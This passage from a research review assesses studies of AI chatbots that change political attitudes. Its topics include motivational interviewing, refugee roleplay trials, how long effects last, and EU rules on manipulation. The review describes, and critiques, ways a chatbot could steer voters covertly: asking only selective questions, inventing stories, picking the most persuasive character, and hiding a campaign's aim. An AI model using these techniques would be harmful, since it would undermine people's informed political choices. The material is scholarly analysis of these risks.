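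Though the person contributes less to this exchange than in self-persuasion, she is more open to changing. This resembles what a good counsellor achieves by not provoking sustain talk (a client's arguments against changing). But a smoker in counselling leaves with reasons that she thought of herself and can check against her own life, while a reader who merely raises no objection may have accepted the message without examining it. Tormala notes that the greater openness could apply to false information as well as true.

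The advantage may also disappear in conversation. The chatbot in the college fees trial did no better when it identified itself as an AI, although it should have done better if people are less guarded when they know they are talking to one.

### When there is little ambivalence to resolve

MI may have had weak results in politics because opinions differ from habits. MI relies on the client's ambivalence. As *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* explains, even someone who isn't motivated to act has some reasons to act, which a counsellor can draw out.

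Many smokers are ambivalent in this way, but a voter may not be. Suppose a chatbot asks a man why he opposes lower college fees for unauthorised immigrants, and he gives six reasons. If the chatbot reflects them accurately, it repeats his own case back to him. To invite a reason in favour, it could ask why he rated his support at two rather than one, but he might reply that he never picks the lowest number.

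A person may also lack the knowledge to argue the other side. A smoker knows how breathless she gets, but few people know how many students a change in fees would affect or what it would cost. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that the arguments people come up with themselves lose their advantage as they become harder to think of. This could explain why giving people information works so well on policies, and it suggests questions would work better on subjects people know from experience, such as caring for a parent or losing a job.

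Clients don't have to be seeking treatment, though. Three-quarters of the groups in Magill and colleagues' analysis were not, and a higher share of change talk still predicted less risky behaviour among them. Self-persuasion may depend on having some doubt about one's present position, rather than on having decided to change it. In *Beyond argumentation*, the Socratic AI had its largest effects on people who started with little confidence in their opinions, which fits this idea.

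Even when a voter is ambivalent, the method's own principles give a reason not to steer them. Miller would stay neutral with a client deciding whether to have children, and most political choices are more like that decision than like injecting heroin. A counsellor can justify encouraging someone to stop injecting heroin by pointing to that person's health, but a campaign that wants a vote can't usually claim to be acting on the voter's behalf.

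A neutral chatbot could ask for the advantages and disadvantages of a policy and give both equal attention. Counsellors have a similar exercise, called a decisional balance. Gaume and colleagues report that Miller and Rose advise against using it with ambivalent clients when the aim is to encourage change, because it also draws out the case for staying the same. They recommend drawing out only change talk, meaning the client's own arguments for change.

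The evidence is mixed but broadly supports that advice. In one trial with college students, a basic MI session reduced drinking after a month compared with assessment alone, but a version with a decisional balance exercise added did not. One meta-analysis of student programmes found that those with the exercise had slightly better results on alcohol problems, but a later one found that they reduced the amount students drank by less.

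A political chatbot modelled on MI therefore has less power to move people in a chosen direction if it respects the principle of neutrality and explores both sides equally. If it instead draws out only the reasons that suit the campaign, it steers people in a way they may not notice. Participants in *Beyond argumentation* felt as much in control with the Socratic AI as people in the comparison groups did, but that feeling would be a poor safeguard against selective questions, because a voter who hears a chatbot repeat only half of her reasons would still recognise them as her own.

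## Whether perspective-taking and stories work when they come from a machine

Questions do little for voters who have nothing to say in reply, so canvassers also tell a story, and they usually ask the voter for one too. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman tested whether the voter's contribution is necessary by distinguishing three strategies. In analogic perspective-taking, voters recall an experience of their own that resembles what the group facing prejudice goes through. In vicarious perspective-giving, they describe the experience of someone they know in the group. In perspective-getting, they only hear about a group member's experience.

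The researchers varied these strategies separately in three field experiments and a survey experiment. In the field experiments, conversations that used only perspective-getting worked as well as the full version, and their effects lasted. So the man who remembered losing his licence might have raised his rating just as much if the canvasser had told him about the roofer without asking for his own story.

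*Analogic perspective taking and attitudes toward political organizations* reports an online experiment that supports the same conclusion. Exchanging stories improved people's opinion of teachers' unions, although it also raised support for some anti-union positions. People who only listened to a story responded similarly.

This is encouraging for AI because a chatbot can tell a story in one message, while getting someone who types slowly to share a memory can take most of a conversation.

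Asking people to imagine another point of view can also backfire. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes experiments in which people wrote arguments from the perspective of someone who disagreed with them. The arguments were good, but they appealed to the other person's values instead of the writers' own. Perspective-taking made people more open only when the other person shared their values. The risk is probably smaller when a chatbot asks someone to imagine a situation, such as a refugee's journey, than when it asks a voter to see taxes as the other party does.

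### Four conversations about refugees

Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026), in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, compared several mechanisms directly. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, and told participants that they were talking to an LLM. Each person had one of four conversations about refugees:

- In the interview, the chatbot asked open questions about the person's beliefs and reflected the answers back, without adding any facts. This is the closest of the four to nonjudgmental listening.
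- In the empathy dialogue, it asked the person to imagine what refugees feel, again without facts.
- In the roleplay, the person played a refugee in six scenes: leaving home, travelling, crossing a border, waiting, meeting a first kindness and starting over. The chatbot described each scene in two or three sentences and asked what the person was thinking or feeling.
- In the correction, it asked for the person's concerns and answered misconceptions with facts.

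A comparison group chatted about cats and dogs, and a sixth group read a flyer about refugees.

The first experiment had 554 participants in the United Kingdom and the second had 250 in Kenya, which hosts more than 600,000 displaced people. Everyone answered the same questions before and after. The table gives the effects on 100-point scales, compared with the chat about pets. An asterisk marks results that chance could easily explain.

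| Conversation | Support for refugees, UK | Policy views, UK | Support for refugees, Kenya | Policy views, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 9.7 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| Empathy dialogue | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 1.0* | 5.5 | 0.9* |
| Correction | 1.1* | 1.3* | 6.9 | 6.4 |

"Support" here means concern and a sense of responsibility for refugees. The policy questions were about whether the government should, for example, spend more on housing refugees or help them find jobs.

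The roleplay was clearly the most effective conversation in the UK. Its effect on policy views was about 0.19 SD, nearly twice what human canvassers usually achieve, although participants answered moments after the chat. The ranking is less certain in Kenya because each group had only about 40 people. The roleplay's lead over correction on support could be due to chance, and correction did slightly better on policy.

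Bashardoust and colleagues also ran a UK experiment with another 554 people, who answered no questions about refugees beforehand and so could not adjust their answers to match or improve on earlier ones. The roleplay raised support by 7.7 points immediately after the chat. None of the other conversations had a detectable effect, and the estimate for the empathy dialogue was slightly negative. The roleplay was the only one of the four conversations that raised support in all three experiments.

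No conversation detectably changed general perceptions of refugees in any of them. The team describes this measure as covering warmth and trustworthiness, but its questions are mostly about threats: whether refugees take jobs, commit more crime or make terrorism more likely. Imagining a cold night at a border gives a person no information about crime rates. It is more surprising that the correction didn't change these answers, because it was meant to correct beliefs of this kind.

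### How much of the roleplay's lead is real

The lead on support is probably exaggerated. The support index appears to average four answers, one of which is how easy the person finds it to imagine being a refugee. Someone who has just spent 12 rounds doing that will naturally say it is easier. If this answer alone rose by 20 points, the index would rise by five, about half the effect in the UK. The policy questions don't have this problem, so the 5.7-point effect on policy views is the better guide.

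The roleplay also lasted 12 rounds, compared with six for the other three conversations. Bashardoust and colleagues adjusted the Kenyan results for the time people spent chatting, and the roleplay's effects hardly changed. But participants had some choice over how long they spent, and those who spent longer may already have been more sympathetic. A fairer comparison would give every conversation the same number of rounds.

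In the roleplay, the chatbot supplied a story one scene at a time and the participant did the imagining. Because it combined both strategies, its result doesn't necessarily contradict Kalla and Broockman, who found that people didn't need to do any perspective-taking to change their attitudes. The empathy dialogue asked people to imagine a refugee's feelings without giving them any scenes, and in the UK its effect on policy views was less than half as large as the roleplay's. This suggests that the scenes mattered more than the imagining. Testing this would have required another group who only read a refugee's story.

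The interview's weak results are also hard to interpret. It was meant to make people reflect on their own views, but UK participants rated it 48 out of 100 for prompting reflection, the same as the chat about cats and dogs. The roleplay scored 70. So this chatbot's open questions didn't provoke much thought, and the experiment didn't test what would happen if they did. A skilled interviewer might have noticed a hesitation and asked about it, whereas this small model was instructed to keep each reply to two or three sentences.

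### A question, an admission and a story

After their trial of deep canvassing by AI, Costello and colleagues used an LLM to help classify the exchanges in the transcripts, and checked which kinds predicted attitude change. The best predictor, for both prejudice and policy views, was a sequence in which the AI asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information were not among the strongest predictors.

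The pattern fits perspective-getting well, since these participants had no story of their own to offer and changed their minds after hearing one. It differs from the finding by Hackenburg's team that the AI was more persuasive when it made more factual claims.

However, the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to the three-step sequence. Whether someone received it depended partly on what they said. Suppose a woman writes that she has never really known an immigrant, and the AI tells her about a care worker who is afraid to drive to her patients. A builder writes that his old firm replaced half his crew with men it paid in cash. The AI has to deal with his grievance first, so the conversation takes a different course. If the woman changes her mind and the builder doesn't, the story may be the reason. But she also had less to defend, and people who readily admit they lack experience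 may be easier to persuade in general.

Another problem is that when researchers compare many kinds of exchange and pick the best predictor, it usually looks stronger than it is, because luck partly determines which one ranks first.

A simple experiment could test the sequence by having the AI ask everyone about their experience of immigration. Whenever a participant said they had none, the software would randomly choose whether the AI told a story, gave facts of the same length or asked another question. All of these participants would have given the same answer, so any difference between the groups would come from what the AI did next. The video calls with human canvassers did randomise the story, and it changed people's views, which makes it more likely that the AI's stories did too.

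### Where a chatbot gets its stories

A chatbot has no life of its own, so any story it tells about itself is false, and any story it tells about someone else is retold or invented. The trials dealt with this in different ways.

Offer-Westort and colleagues were the most cautious, since their system used only prewritten accounts of other people's experiences. Kalla's team also supplied some of its chatbot's stories, but gave one version of the chatbot an invented life as a teacher.

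Crabtree and colleagues gave the model more freedom and allowed it to simulate personal stories. In one of their example conversations, the chatbot mentions a mother who grew closer to her transgender son by supporting him. It gives no name, place or source, so the reader can't tell whether she exists. In another, it uses the phrase "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness" while urging a participant to take political action. The phrase is false in a similar way to an invented story, because it presents the software as a person with convictions.

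The refugee roleplay avoids most of the difficulty. Bashardoust and colleagues instructed the chatbot to guide the scenes and never to play the refugee itself. When it describes a volunteer offering soup and a blanket, the participant understands that the scene is an exercise, not an account of something that happened.

Another solution is to base a fictional story on real events and tell readers it is fictional. In *When hearts meet minds*, Adida, Lo and colleagues tested a written story, with no chatbot involved, about Abdi, a Muslim refugee from Somalia who settles in the United States. They based it on newspaper reports, and at the end of the survey they told readers that Abdi was fictional and linked to the reports. A chatbot could do the same, but it would need a checked collection of sources.

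None of these trials tested whether a story has to be true to change someone's mind. Two findings suggest it doesn't. Canvassers did just as well when they showed a video of somebody else's experience, and the chatbot was no more effective when it posed as a teacher. But the people in the video were real, and Adida and colleagues revealed that Abdi was fictional only after readers had answered the questions. Readers who learn earlier that a story is invented may dismiss it, or may feel tricked and shift against its message. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same story and randomly labelling it as one person's true account, a composite of several real cases or the work of an AI.

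Even if invented stories work as well as true ones, only a true story is evidence that such a thing has happened. An invented story can make a rare event seem typical, and a chatbot can choose a new protagonist for each listener.

The choice of character can affect how persuasive a story is. In a pilot study, Adida and colleagues compared two versions of the story, one about a refugee and the other about a Muslim refugee. Both made readers about equally warm towards refugees, but the Muslim refugee's story had only half as much effect on support for admitting more of them. A campaign that cared only about results would have its chatbot use the more persuasive character every time. Human canvassers also choose their stories, but they have only a few.

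### Why correcting facts did so little in Britain

Factual correction raised UK policy support by only 1.3 points, yet facts supplied by AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories and shifted opinions on hundreds of policies. The topic, the outcome measured or the chatbot itself could explain the difference.

Bashardoust and colleagues favour the topic as an explanation, arguing that attitudes to refugees depend less on factual beliefs than on a sense of threat, on who seems to deserve help, and on people's identities. Many objections contain no factual error to correct. If a woman says that her daughter has been waiting four years for a council flat, she may be right, and a chatbot that looks for a misconception has little to offer her. The conspiracy experiments, by contrast, recruited people who believed a specific claim that the AI could rebut.

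But the topic can't be the whole explanation, because correction worked in Kenya. The Kenyan participants were much younger and had far more contact with refugees. They may have had more use for the facts, or trusted them more, but the groups were too small to tell.

The clearest evidence that the outcome matters comes from the main experiment by Adida and colleagues, with 9,407 Americans. They first looked for a false belief associated with hostility to refugees, and found that people underestimate how long the US government spends vetting them. Vetting typically took 18 to 24 months, but the most common guess was six to 12. The researchers then randomly assigned people to read about the vetting, to read Abdi's story, to read both or to read nothing.

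The information raised the share of people who knew how long vetting takes by 50 percentage points, but it didn't make people warmer towards refugees or more willing to write to the White House on their behalf. There was weak evidence that it reduced support for admitting more refugees. Abdi's story didn't teach people how long vetting takes, but it raised warmth by about six points on a 100-point scale and increased both support for admitting refugees and willingness to write. The combined text improved all four outcomes, though neither part made the other more effective.

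One explanation is that the hostility caused the false belief, rather than the other way around. A man who dislikes refugees may assume that the government lets them in carelessly, and he will still dislike them after learning that it doesn't.

The comparison group had no placebo text, so Abdi's readers may have been trying to please the researchers. But people who read about vetting had as much reason to do that, and they didn't become warmer.

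The idea that correction changes beliefs but not feelings can't fully explain the British result either, because the chatbot didn't change people's beliefs about refugees and crime. This suggests that the problem was the chatbot itself. It ran on a small model, could write only two or three sentences at a time, and was told to avoid long lists and encourage reflection. Over six rounds it could write at most 18 sentences, some of them questions, while the AI that outperformed the debaters made about 37 factual claims per conversation.

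The flyer supports this explanation. People who read it became 3.0 points more favourable to pro-refugee policies than those who chatted about pets, a difference that chance would not easily explain. The estimated effect of the correction chatbot was less than half as large. The flyer gave figures on displacement and employment and a few lines about people who flee because they fear for their children's lives, so it wasn't purely factual. Still, it apparently did at least as well as the chatbot, which tried to tailor facts to each person.

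A single trial could separate the three explanations. Researchers would recruit people who are wary of refugees and ask each person for their main reason. They would randomly assign each person to a small or a leading model and to one of four kinds of conversation, all the same length: facts, a story, both, or another topic. Afterwards they would measure belief in any false claim the person had made, warmth towards refugees and views on policy.

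If the topic is the obstacle, facts should work on people whose reason was a false claim but not on those who gave a reason like the wait for a council flat. If the result depends on which outcome is measured, facts from either model should correct the false claim but leave warmth unchanged. If the British chatbot was too weak, the leading model should succeed with facts where the small one fails.

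The design has eight groups and would need about 1,600 people in each to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD between any two. The total of about 12,800 is large for a study of prejudice, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had six times as many participants.

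## How long the effects last

Nearly all the AI results so far come from surveys that people answered moments after the chat. Deep canvassing earned its reputation because its effects lasted for months, so a chatbot has to match it in later surveys as well as the first. Researchers have surveyed participants again in at least nine studies. In most of the political studies that give a clear figure, between a third and three-fifths of the effect remained after three to five weeks. When chats reduced belief in conspiracy theories, that belief barely recovered in two months. No study shows that the effects last longer when a chatbot listens than when it argues.

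Sheen's master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), has the longest follow-up. Sheen had a chatbot argue for letting people buy and sell kidneys, then surveyed participants for another 18 weeks. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had a chatbot draw people towards the middle on US support for Ukraine and surveyed them again a month later.

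### The follow-ups side by side

The table gives effects relative to a comparison group. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Dropout is the share of participants who missed the later survey, and a dash means the main results give no number.

| Study and outcome | Interval | Straight after | Later | Retention | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
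| *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, chatbot | 5 weeks | 0.363 points of 5 | 0.206 | 57% | 34% |
| The same trial, human video | 5 weeks | 0.349 points of 5 | 0.196 | 56% | 34% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o | 1 month | About 10 points of 100 | About 4 | 36–42% | – |
| Costello and colleagues, prejudice | 5 weeks | 0.12 SD | 2.56 points of 100 | 30–40% in an earlier draft | – |
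| Crabtree and colleagues, attitudes | 1 week | 0.088 SD | 0.087 SD* | 99% | 57% |
| The same trial, warmth | 1 week | 3.9 points of 100 | 1.7* | 43% | 57% |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, roleplay, support for refugees | 2 weeks | 7.7 points of 100 | 5.9* | 77% | 6% |
| The same trial, roleplay, policy views | 2 weeks | 7.6 points of 100* | 9.6* | 126% | 6% |
| Velez and colleagues, opinion of social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | 60% | 14% |
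| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* | 2 months | 16.8 points of 100 | No detectable change | About 100% | 14% |
| Walter, distance from the midpoint | 1 month | 0.39 points on a 7-point scale | Still significant | – | 30% |
| Sheen, all four kinds of argument | 7 weeks | 0.42 | 0.14* | 33% | 29% |
| The same experiment | 18 weeks | 0.42 | 0.13* | 31% | 45% |

The 10-point figure for GPT-4o is an inference. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that a conversation was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than a written message, which implies effects of about 7 points for the message and about 10 for the conversation.

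The first two rows are the most informative because they compare an AI with a human message on the same questions and at the same times. The chatbot's effect faded at about the same rate as the video's, although people had to reply to the chatbot and only had to watch the video. Taking part in a conversation did not visibly make the effect last longer.

### What the percentages hide

The two rows for Crabtree and colleagues are easy to misread. Both are doubly robust estimates, which combine two ways of correcting for the people who left. The estimated effect on the attitude index was 0.088 SD at first and 0.087 SD a week later, but only the first is statistically significant. The later estimate is less precise because only 1,155 of the original 2,877 people answered, so the effect at that point could lie anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.20 SD. It could have disappeared completely, stayed the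 same, or even grown.

The effect on warmth towards transgender people seems to have faded from 3.9 points to 1.7, but the later figure has a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way, so the drop could be due to chance. The effect on willingness to act shows the clearest sign of fading. It fell from 0.23 SD to 0.04 SD, and the range around the later estimate excludes the earlier one.

The retention estimate also depends on the statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, the effect on attitudes rose from 0.127 to 0.186 SD, which would mean 146% retention. The effect of a six-turn chat is unlikely to have grown by almost half after the chat ended. More probably, the people who came back differed from those who didn't.

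Even the better-looking percentages are rough. If the errors in the two surveys were independent, the 57% for the chatbot on college fees could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and the 60% for social media could be anywhere from almost nothing to complete retention.

Dropout adds another uncertainty. The conspiracy study's team assumed that everyone who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, which cut the effect from 16.8 points to 12.7, or 76% of its original size. (These figures predate the correction to the study's screening of participants.) The same assumption would lower the share of the college fees chatbot's effect that lasted from 57% to 37%, because a third of its participants left. This assumption is pessimistic, since someone can skip a survey without changing their mind back.

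Some of the reduction in prejudice in the AI canvassing study lasted, even though the second survey took place during the 2024 election campaign. How much lasted is unclear, because the figures in the study's two drafts are hard to reconcile. The earlier draft, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported that the effects on prejudice and policy support endured at 30 to 40% of their initial size. In the current draft, Costello and colleagues report that prejudice was still 2.56 points lower after five weeks. If answers had an SD of 25 points, that would be 0.10 SD, or about 85% of the immediate effect. For 2.56 points to be only 40% of the immediate effect, the SD would have to be around 50 points, which happens only if half the people answer 0 and half answer 100. The team probably analysed or standardised the two figures differently.

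### Why belief in conspiracy theories stayed down

The conspiracy result differs from the rest in that belief had not detectably risen again after ten days or two months. The estimated change between the chat and the last survey was 0.03 points on a 100-point scale, give or take about two points.

Perhaps giving up a specific claim for good is easier than keeping a new attitude toward a policy. Once people learn why a photograph looked suspicious, they have little reason to suspect it again. But someone who has become more supportive of lower college fees for immigrants will probably hear arguments against the policy within a month, from relatives or on the news.

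Participants rated the same sentence before the chat, after it and at both follow-ups, so the effect may also have lasted partly because some tried to be consistent with their earlier answers. Bashardoust and colleagues left out the pre-chat survey in their two-week experiment partly to avoid this problem. This explanation is less convincing after two months than after ten days, because few people would still remember the exact number they had chosen.

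Using facts can't be enough to make the effect last, because GPT-4o's conversations about British politics also relied heavily on factual claims and lost more than half of their effect in a month.

### A disguised follow-up

People who recognise a follow-up survey may remember what the researchers wanted and answer accordingly. Walter, an economist at the German research centre ZEW, tried to prevent this by disguising the second survey with a different researcher account, a new design and unrelated questions.

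The first survey had asked 811 Americans how much the next administration should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale. Walter excluded people who chose the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. The rest chatted with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. In some of these chats, GPT-4o had instructions to draw the person towards the midpoint using a list of fact-checked arguments. A third of these people moved closer to it, versus 9% of the comparison group.

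About 29 days later, 70% of participants answered the disguised survey, and the effect was still statistically significant. These participants had responded to the original chat about as strongly as the full group, so selective dropout probably doesn't explain the result.

The comparison chatbot is a more serious problem. It was instructed to validate people's opinions and strengthen their confidence in them, which could have inflated the measured effect by making the comparison group more extreme. The gap between that group's liberals and conservatives barely grew during the chat, from 1.80 points to 1.84. But people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one later, and validation may have slowed that shift over the following month.

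This chatbot moved people on both sides towards the middle, so it could succeed without changing the average view. A campaign that wants more support for Ukraine would therefore gain little from it.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared the AI with written arguments and with other participants who could earn $1 for persuading their partner. The AI moved people 0.14 points closer to the midpoint, the written arguments 0.24 and the human persuaders 0.10, with no detectable differences between them. Walter measured opinions only before and after, so the experiment can't show whether the effect of a conversation lasts longer than the effect of written arguments.

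### Four kinds of argument over 18 weeks

Sheen expected conversations to have lasting effects because people have to think about an argument to answer it. For the first experiment, Sheen recruited Americans through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 632 of them. Sheen chose kidney sales as the topic partly because experts and the public disagree about them. About 80% of economists support legalising them, compared with 44% of the public.

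GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those in the other trials, argued for legal sales in one of four ways: utilitarian arguments about the overall benefit to society, deontological arguments about moral duties, emotional appeals, or a story. Participants could reply three times, which took about four minutes in all. The comparison group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

Everyone rated legal kidney markets from 1 to 9 at the start, straight after, and one, seven and 18 weeks later. The first five rows below show how much each group's ratings had changed since the start. The last row compares everyone who talked to the chatbot with the comparison group. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant.

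| | Straight after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19* | 0.25* |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14* | 0.08* |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17* | 0.18* | 0.07* |
| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24* |
| Comparison group | 0.04* | 0.03* | 0.04* | 0.02* |
| All arguments versus comparison group | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.14* | 0.13* |

Sheen concludes that only narrative arguments were still effective at seven weeks, but the data don't show that stories, which canvassers rely on, lasted longer than other arguments. The narrative effect was 0.22 and narrowly significant (*p* = .045), while the utilitarian effect was 0.19 and narrowly missed significance (*p* = .08). With about 90 people per argument, the margin of error on that 0.03 difference is roughly 0.3. A direct test found no sign that the groups had changed by different amounts (*p* = .77).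 By 18 weeks the narrative effect was no longer significant either, and the utilitarian estimate was slightly larger.

Ranking the arguments by retention would again put a different type first. Emotional arguments kept 78% of their effect at seven weeks, compared with 42% for narrative ones, but only because their initial effect was so small.

The chatbot as a whole may have had a lasting effect, but at 18 weeks the difference between people who had talked to it and the comparison group was not statistically significant. The chatbot group was still 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, a statistically significant change, while the comparison group had changed by −0.04 points. The difference between the groups is the relevant test because it removes any change that would have happened without the chatbot.

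Sheen's figures also make the effect seem to fade faster than it did, because they divide each average change by how much individual changes varied, and that variation grew over time. Measured in points on the nine-point scale, people who had talked to the chatbot rose by about 0.57 immediately afterward. At 18 weeks the rise was 0.32 points, or 56% of the original change, although only about half the participants remained.

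A second experiment, with 867 people and GPT-4o, covered free trade as well as kidneys. The chatbot told people either why their own party favoured the policy or why the other party opposed it. The effect relative to the comparison group fell from 0.36 to 0.13 within a week and was no longer statistically significant.

Sheen also asked participants what they remembered. Those with more vivid memories of the chat had changed their minds slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but accurate recall of the argument made no difference. People may keep a conclusion after forgetting the reason for it, or those who changed their minds may have found the chat more memorable.

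### What a listening chatbot would have to retain

A listening chatbot could still be a better choice than an information-led one if its effect started smaller but faded more slowly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the information prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points and the deep canvassing prompt by about 6.8. If the information-led chat kept 40% of its effect after a month, in line with the average for GPT-4o, 4.2 points would remain. The listening-led chat would have to keep more than about 62% of its effect to exceed that.

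In general, the listening-led chat's retention has to exceed the information-led chat's retention multiplied by 10.6 / 6.8, or about 1.56:

| Information-led chat keeps | Points remaining | Listening-led chat must keep more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 | 31% |
| 40% | 4.2 | 62% |
| 60% | 6.4 | 94% |
| 70% | 7.4 | 109% |

If the information-led chat keeps more than about 64%, the listening-led one can overtake it only if its effect grows after the conversation ends.

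A retention of 62% is plausible. The college fees chatbot, which had canvassing-style instructions, retained 57% of its effect after five weeks. But that chatbot also made arguments, and it addressed a different issue in a different country, so its figure can't replace the missing one.

No trial appears to have been large enough to show whether the effects of listening last longer than those of informing. Bashardoust and colleagues came closest, by surveying people two weeks after one of four kinds of chat. The estimated effects on policy views were 4.2 points for an interview, 2.2 for an empathy dialogue, 9.6 for a roleplay and 4.3 for a factual correction. With around 90 people per group, each estimate has a margin of error of about nine points. None of the four had a detectable effect on policy views straight after the chat either, so there was no established effect to track over time.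 The team calculates that confirming even the roleplay's effect, the largest of the four, would take about 200 people per group.

Sheen compared four kinds of argument, none of which involved listening. In Crabtree and colleagues' trial, people warmed more at first if the chatbot had addressed their moral concerns more closely. But among people who were equally warm straight after the chat, how closely it had addressed their concerns did not predict greater warmth a week later. The researchers didn't randomise how closely the chatbot addressed people's concerns, so this is only weak evidence that tailoring fails to make an effect last.

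Hackenburg's team may already have the data for a better comparison. It randomly assigned eight prompts, including one for information and one for deep canvassing, and a month later resurveyed the participants who had talked with GPT-4o. The main results combine all the prompts into one retention figure for each set of conversations. Separate figures would at least show whether the effects of the information and deep canvassing prompts fade at different rates, although that deep canvassing prompt left out the exchange of stories.

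### Compared with the human record

Retention percentages make AI look worse than human canvassers because the AI trials first measure the effect within minutes of the chat, whereas the Miami trial first measured it after three days. Suppose a chatbot's effect is 0.20 SD right after a chat, 0.12 SD three days later and 0.10 SD after three months. The three-month effect is 50% of the immediate effect but 83% of the three-day effect, which is the baseline used in Miami.

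The size of the later effect is a fairer basis for comparison. The social media conversations still had an effect of 0.10 SD after three weeks, about the same as the effect of most human deep canvassing. But few people are as invested in their opinion of social media as in their views on immigration, and Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media.

The AI evidence also covers a shorter period than the human evidence. The longest that AI has clearly changed political attitudes, relative to a comparison group, is five weeks. The Miami effects lasted three months, and some of the human results on immigration lasted five or six months. The conspiracy study followed people for two months, but it concerned factual beliefs rather than political attitudes. Sheen's follow-up at 18 weeks was later than Miami's, but the effect by then was too uncertain to count as matching the Miami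 result.

Follow-up in AI counselling is even shorter. The trial of the chatbot for smokers ended after a week and had no comparison group, so it can't show how long a motivational interview with an AI affects confidence about quitting, let alone smoking itself.

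## What the evidence means for safeguards against manipulation

If part of a chatbot's effect lasts for weeks, the same technique can help a smoker quit or win votes for a campaign that hides its role in the conversation. Rules meant to allow the first use and prevent the second need a criterion other than warmth or success at persuading, because good counsellors are also warm and good arguments also persuade people.

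### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's ability to decide. Either can involve emotion. A refugee's fear is relevant to how a country should treat refugees, so an accurate description of it can be part of a rational case.

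They also distinguish harm done by the process of persuasion from harm done by its outcome. A chatbot that shames a man into dieting wrongs him even if he ends up healthier. If it instead gives him sound reasons to diet, the process doesn't wrong him in that way, but the outcome is still harmful if he develops an eating disorder.

Rapport is a difficult case for this account. El-Sayed and colleagues list politeness, mirroring, praise and simulated empathy among the features that build trust. They think building trust carries some inherent risk, because trust helps a manipulator as much as an honest adviser, and because a machine that acts as if it cares gives a false impression. But a chatbot can reflect what people say without claiming to feel anything, for example by saying "You need those ten minutes, and the stairs worry you" rather than "I know how hard that is." A developer could therefore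 keep most of a counsellor's technique without making the chatbot pretend to care.

Later accounts give concealment a larger role. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats influence as manipulative when it covertly serves an aim that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect, whether or not it benefits the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be covert. For example, a salesman who plays on a widow's loneliness may be manipulating her even if she can see what he is doing.

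These accounts can disagree about a warm, question-led conversation with an undeclared aim. Suppose a chatbot asks a woman about caring for her mother, reflects her answers accurately, and asks only for reasons to support a new tax to fund care. It doesn't mention that it works for the campaign behind the tax. It tells her nothing false, and every reason is her own. *The Hidden Puppet Master* would count the hidden aim heavily against the chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues would give more weight to the selective questions, because their list of mechanisms includes cherry-picking and the chatbot has cherry-picked from her own reasons.

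Selective questions are worse when their aim is hidden. Someone who knew that a campaign had written the questions could consider what they left out. Miller recommends neutrality about a client's personal choices, which protects against the same problem, but a campaign has no motive to be neutral.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only when four conditions are met. Someone must place the system on the market, put it into service or use it. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must be intended to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

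The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban on manipulation can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, because a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. A system that persuades lawfully may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it explains its objectives, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. A listening chatbot that hides its aim therefore lacks one of these features.

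It is still unlikely to break the law. The main harms in the guidelines are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and the examples include self-harm, fraud and dependence on a companion app. Someone who comes to view a tax more favourably has suffered none of these. A covert campaign aimed at millions might qualify, because the number of people affected is a factor and the guidelines mention wider harm to society. But under the same guidelines, authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

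Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, has a much lower threshold. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, whether or not harm is likely, but they don't have to disclose what the chatbot is meant to achieve. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) contrasts this with the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots. Those rules require advertisements to name their sponsor and to explain how any personal data were used for targeting.

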